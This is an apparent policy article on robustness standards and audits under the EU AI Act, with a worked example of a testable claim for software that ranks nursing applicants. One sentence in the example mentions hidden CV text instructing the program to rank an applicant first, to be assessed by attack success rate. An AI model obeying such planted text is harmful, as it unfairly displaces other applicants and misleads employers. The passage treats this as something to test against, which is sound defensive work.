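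The example supports the claim that context matters, but it also shows a limit of sector-specific standards. Both classifiers belong to the same sector, so a standard for "medical imaging" would still have to leave the choice of test open or specify tests for individual tasks. The difference in tests may also reflect what each research team wanted to study. A hospital that bought the kidney classifier would still need to know how it handles slides from another laboratory.

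Tamponi and colleagues propose three layers. General standards would define shared principles and terms. Standards for each domain would list, for each stage of development, the relevant perturbations with their causes and possible remedies. A shared repository, run by the European standards organisations, would collect recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks along with their known limitations. Providers could add new methods and report their experience, and the organisations would use both when updating the official recommendations.

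The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, recommends in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that standards set a small number of requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary. It also wants the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission formally asked the standards organisations for specifications for particular domains where relevant, and for at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them.

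There is still a good case for general standards. They cover products that fit no established sector, including those not yet invented, and they need fewer committees. The responsible European committee already had 35 standards under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). A separate robustness standard for every domain would add many more to a programme that has missed two deadlines.

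A general standard also leaves room for new methods. If the EU had written the ImageNet-C benchmark into law, providers would still have to report their scores on it, even though many models now learn from web images with damage similar to that in the benchmark's images. The repository would address this problem too, if somebody removes outdated tests.

Comparability is a weaker argument for a general standard than it seems, because two providers can follow the same standard and still report figures that a buyer cannot compare. They will use the same vocabulary and similar procedures, but one may report the drop in accuracy under blur and the other the share of tests with typing errors that its system fails. The figures are comparable only if both providers use the same test, and defining that test usually requires a more specific document.

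Procedures seem to transfer between sectors much better than thresholds. A general standard can require every provider to name the perturbations, set the threshold before testing and retest after an update, while a sector-specific standard lists the perturbations and gives the thresholds. The 2026 amendments move in this direction for regulated products by requiring the Commission to request standards that help providers comply with both the AI Act and the relevant product law. Recruitment has no such product law, so only general standards might cover software that ranks applicants.

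The repository is probably the quickest part of the proposal to build, but companies have little reason to publish their failures. Following the repository's advice also would not bring the legal benefit of following a harmonised standard. Access to the standards is another problem. DIN sells the draft of Part 3, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026), from €76.70, and Tamponi and colleagues observe that researchers often use other definitions of robustness because they can't freely read the official one.

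### What an audit should check

Auditors judge whether test results and other evidence support a stated conclusion. In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a list of what robustness audits should cover. They reviewed 74 studies selected from 2,890 records and derived 43 requirements in 16 categories. The 128 practitioners they surveyed then rated every requirement and made 586 substantive comments.

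The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the ratings. The team classed 41 of the requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported. In response to the comments, the team clarified the wording and added a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains, which the practitioners did not rate. This addition is important because recruitment software built on another firm's language model may behave differently after that firm updates the model.

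High agreement among practitioners is encouraging, but agreeing that an audit should do something is easier than paying for it or showing that it works. The team measured how relevant and practical the requirements seemed to practitioners, but has not yet tested the requirements in real audits.

The study's definition of a robustness claim is already useful. A claim has to name what is being assessed, the behaviour with its acceptance criterion, and the conditions. "Our software is robust to differences between CVs" does not qualify, because no result could prove it false.

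### A claim about software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a hospital group uses a program to rank applicants for nursing posts. About 200 people apply for each vacancy, and a recruiter reads only the CVs of the top 20. The system-level requirement is that nobody should lose the chance of an interview because of how their CV looks. A checkable claim could read as follows:

| Part of the claim | Content |
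|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the program, including the software that extracts text from each CV, as the hospital group has configured it |
| Behaviour | Applicants in the top 20 stay there when only the presentation of their CV changes |
| Conditions | A two-column layout, a scanned copy, a different date format, or a common synonym for a job title, with all other applicants' CVs unchanged |
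| Metric | The share of top-20 applicants who drop out of the top 20, calculated separately for each change |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 6 of 600 applicants, taken from 30 past vacancies, drop out under each change |

If the 600 results are independent, six or fewer dropouts give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. An outside auditor could check the claim by submitting altered CVs and reading the rankings, without access to the model's internals.

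The reported failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a two-column layout would remove two of the 20 shortlisted applicants from the shortlist. That is 10% of the applicants who could be removed, but a provider who tested all 200 applicants and counted removals would report 1%.

The criterion is strict for a program that works alone. If the applicant in 20th place dropped out half the time after a trivial change, that alone would give a rate of 2.5%. The hospital group could solve much of this problem without changing the model by having the recruiter read the top 25. Anyone originally in the top 20 would then have a margin of at least five places, though the recruiter would have a quarter more applications to read. The claim would have to change to count only applicants who fall from the top 20 to below 25th place. Article 15(4) allows organisational measures like this one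 as well as technical ones.

A program that ranked applicants alphabetically would pass this test, so the provider also needs an accuracy requirement. The reference for accuracy is less certain here than in breast screening, because no one finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. The provider would have to rely on experienced recruiters' judgements and report how often the recruiters disagree.

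Recruiters can also help to choose the conditions. Following the approach Hu and colleagues used for photographs of cars, the provider could show recruiters the same CV in two layouts and check whether their decisions stay the same. They probably would for nurses, but claiming the same for graphic designers would be wrong because layout is part of the evidence of their skill. Hidden text instructing the program to rank the applicant first needs a separate claim under paragraph 5, with an attack success rate and a stated number of attempts.

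The Act leaves the provider to set the figure of 6 in 600, and for recruitment software no outside body has to check the provider's assessment before the product goes on sale. But the provider gains from a loose limit, and the applicants who lose interviews have no say in it. At 2%, 200 of every 10,000 shortlisted applicants would lose their place because of a change of layout. Whether that is tolerable is not a technical question, so a recruitment standard should set the maximum, and employers, equality bodies and job seekers' representatives should help to write it. Employers could still demand a lower figure. Until such a standard exists, the provider should publish its limit and the reasons for it before running the test.
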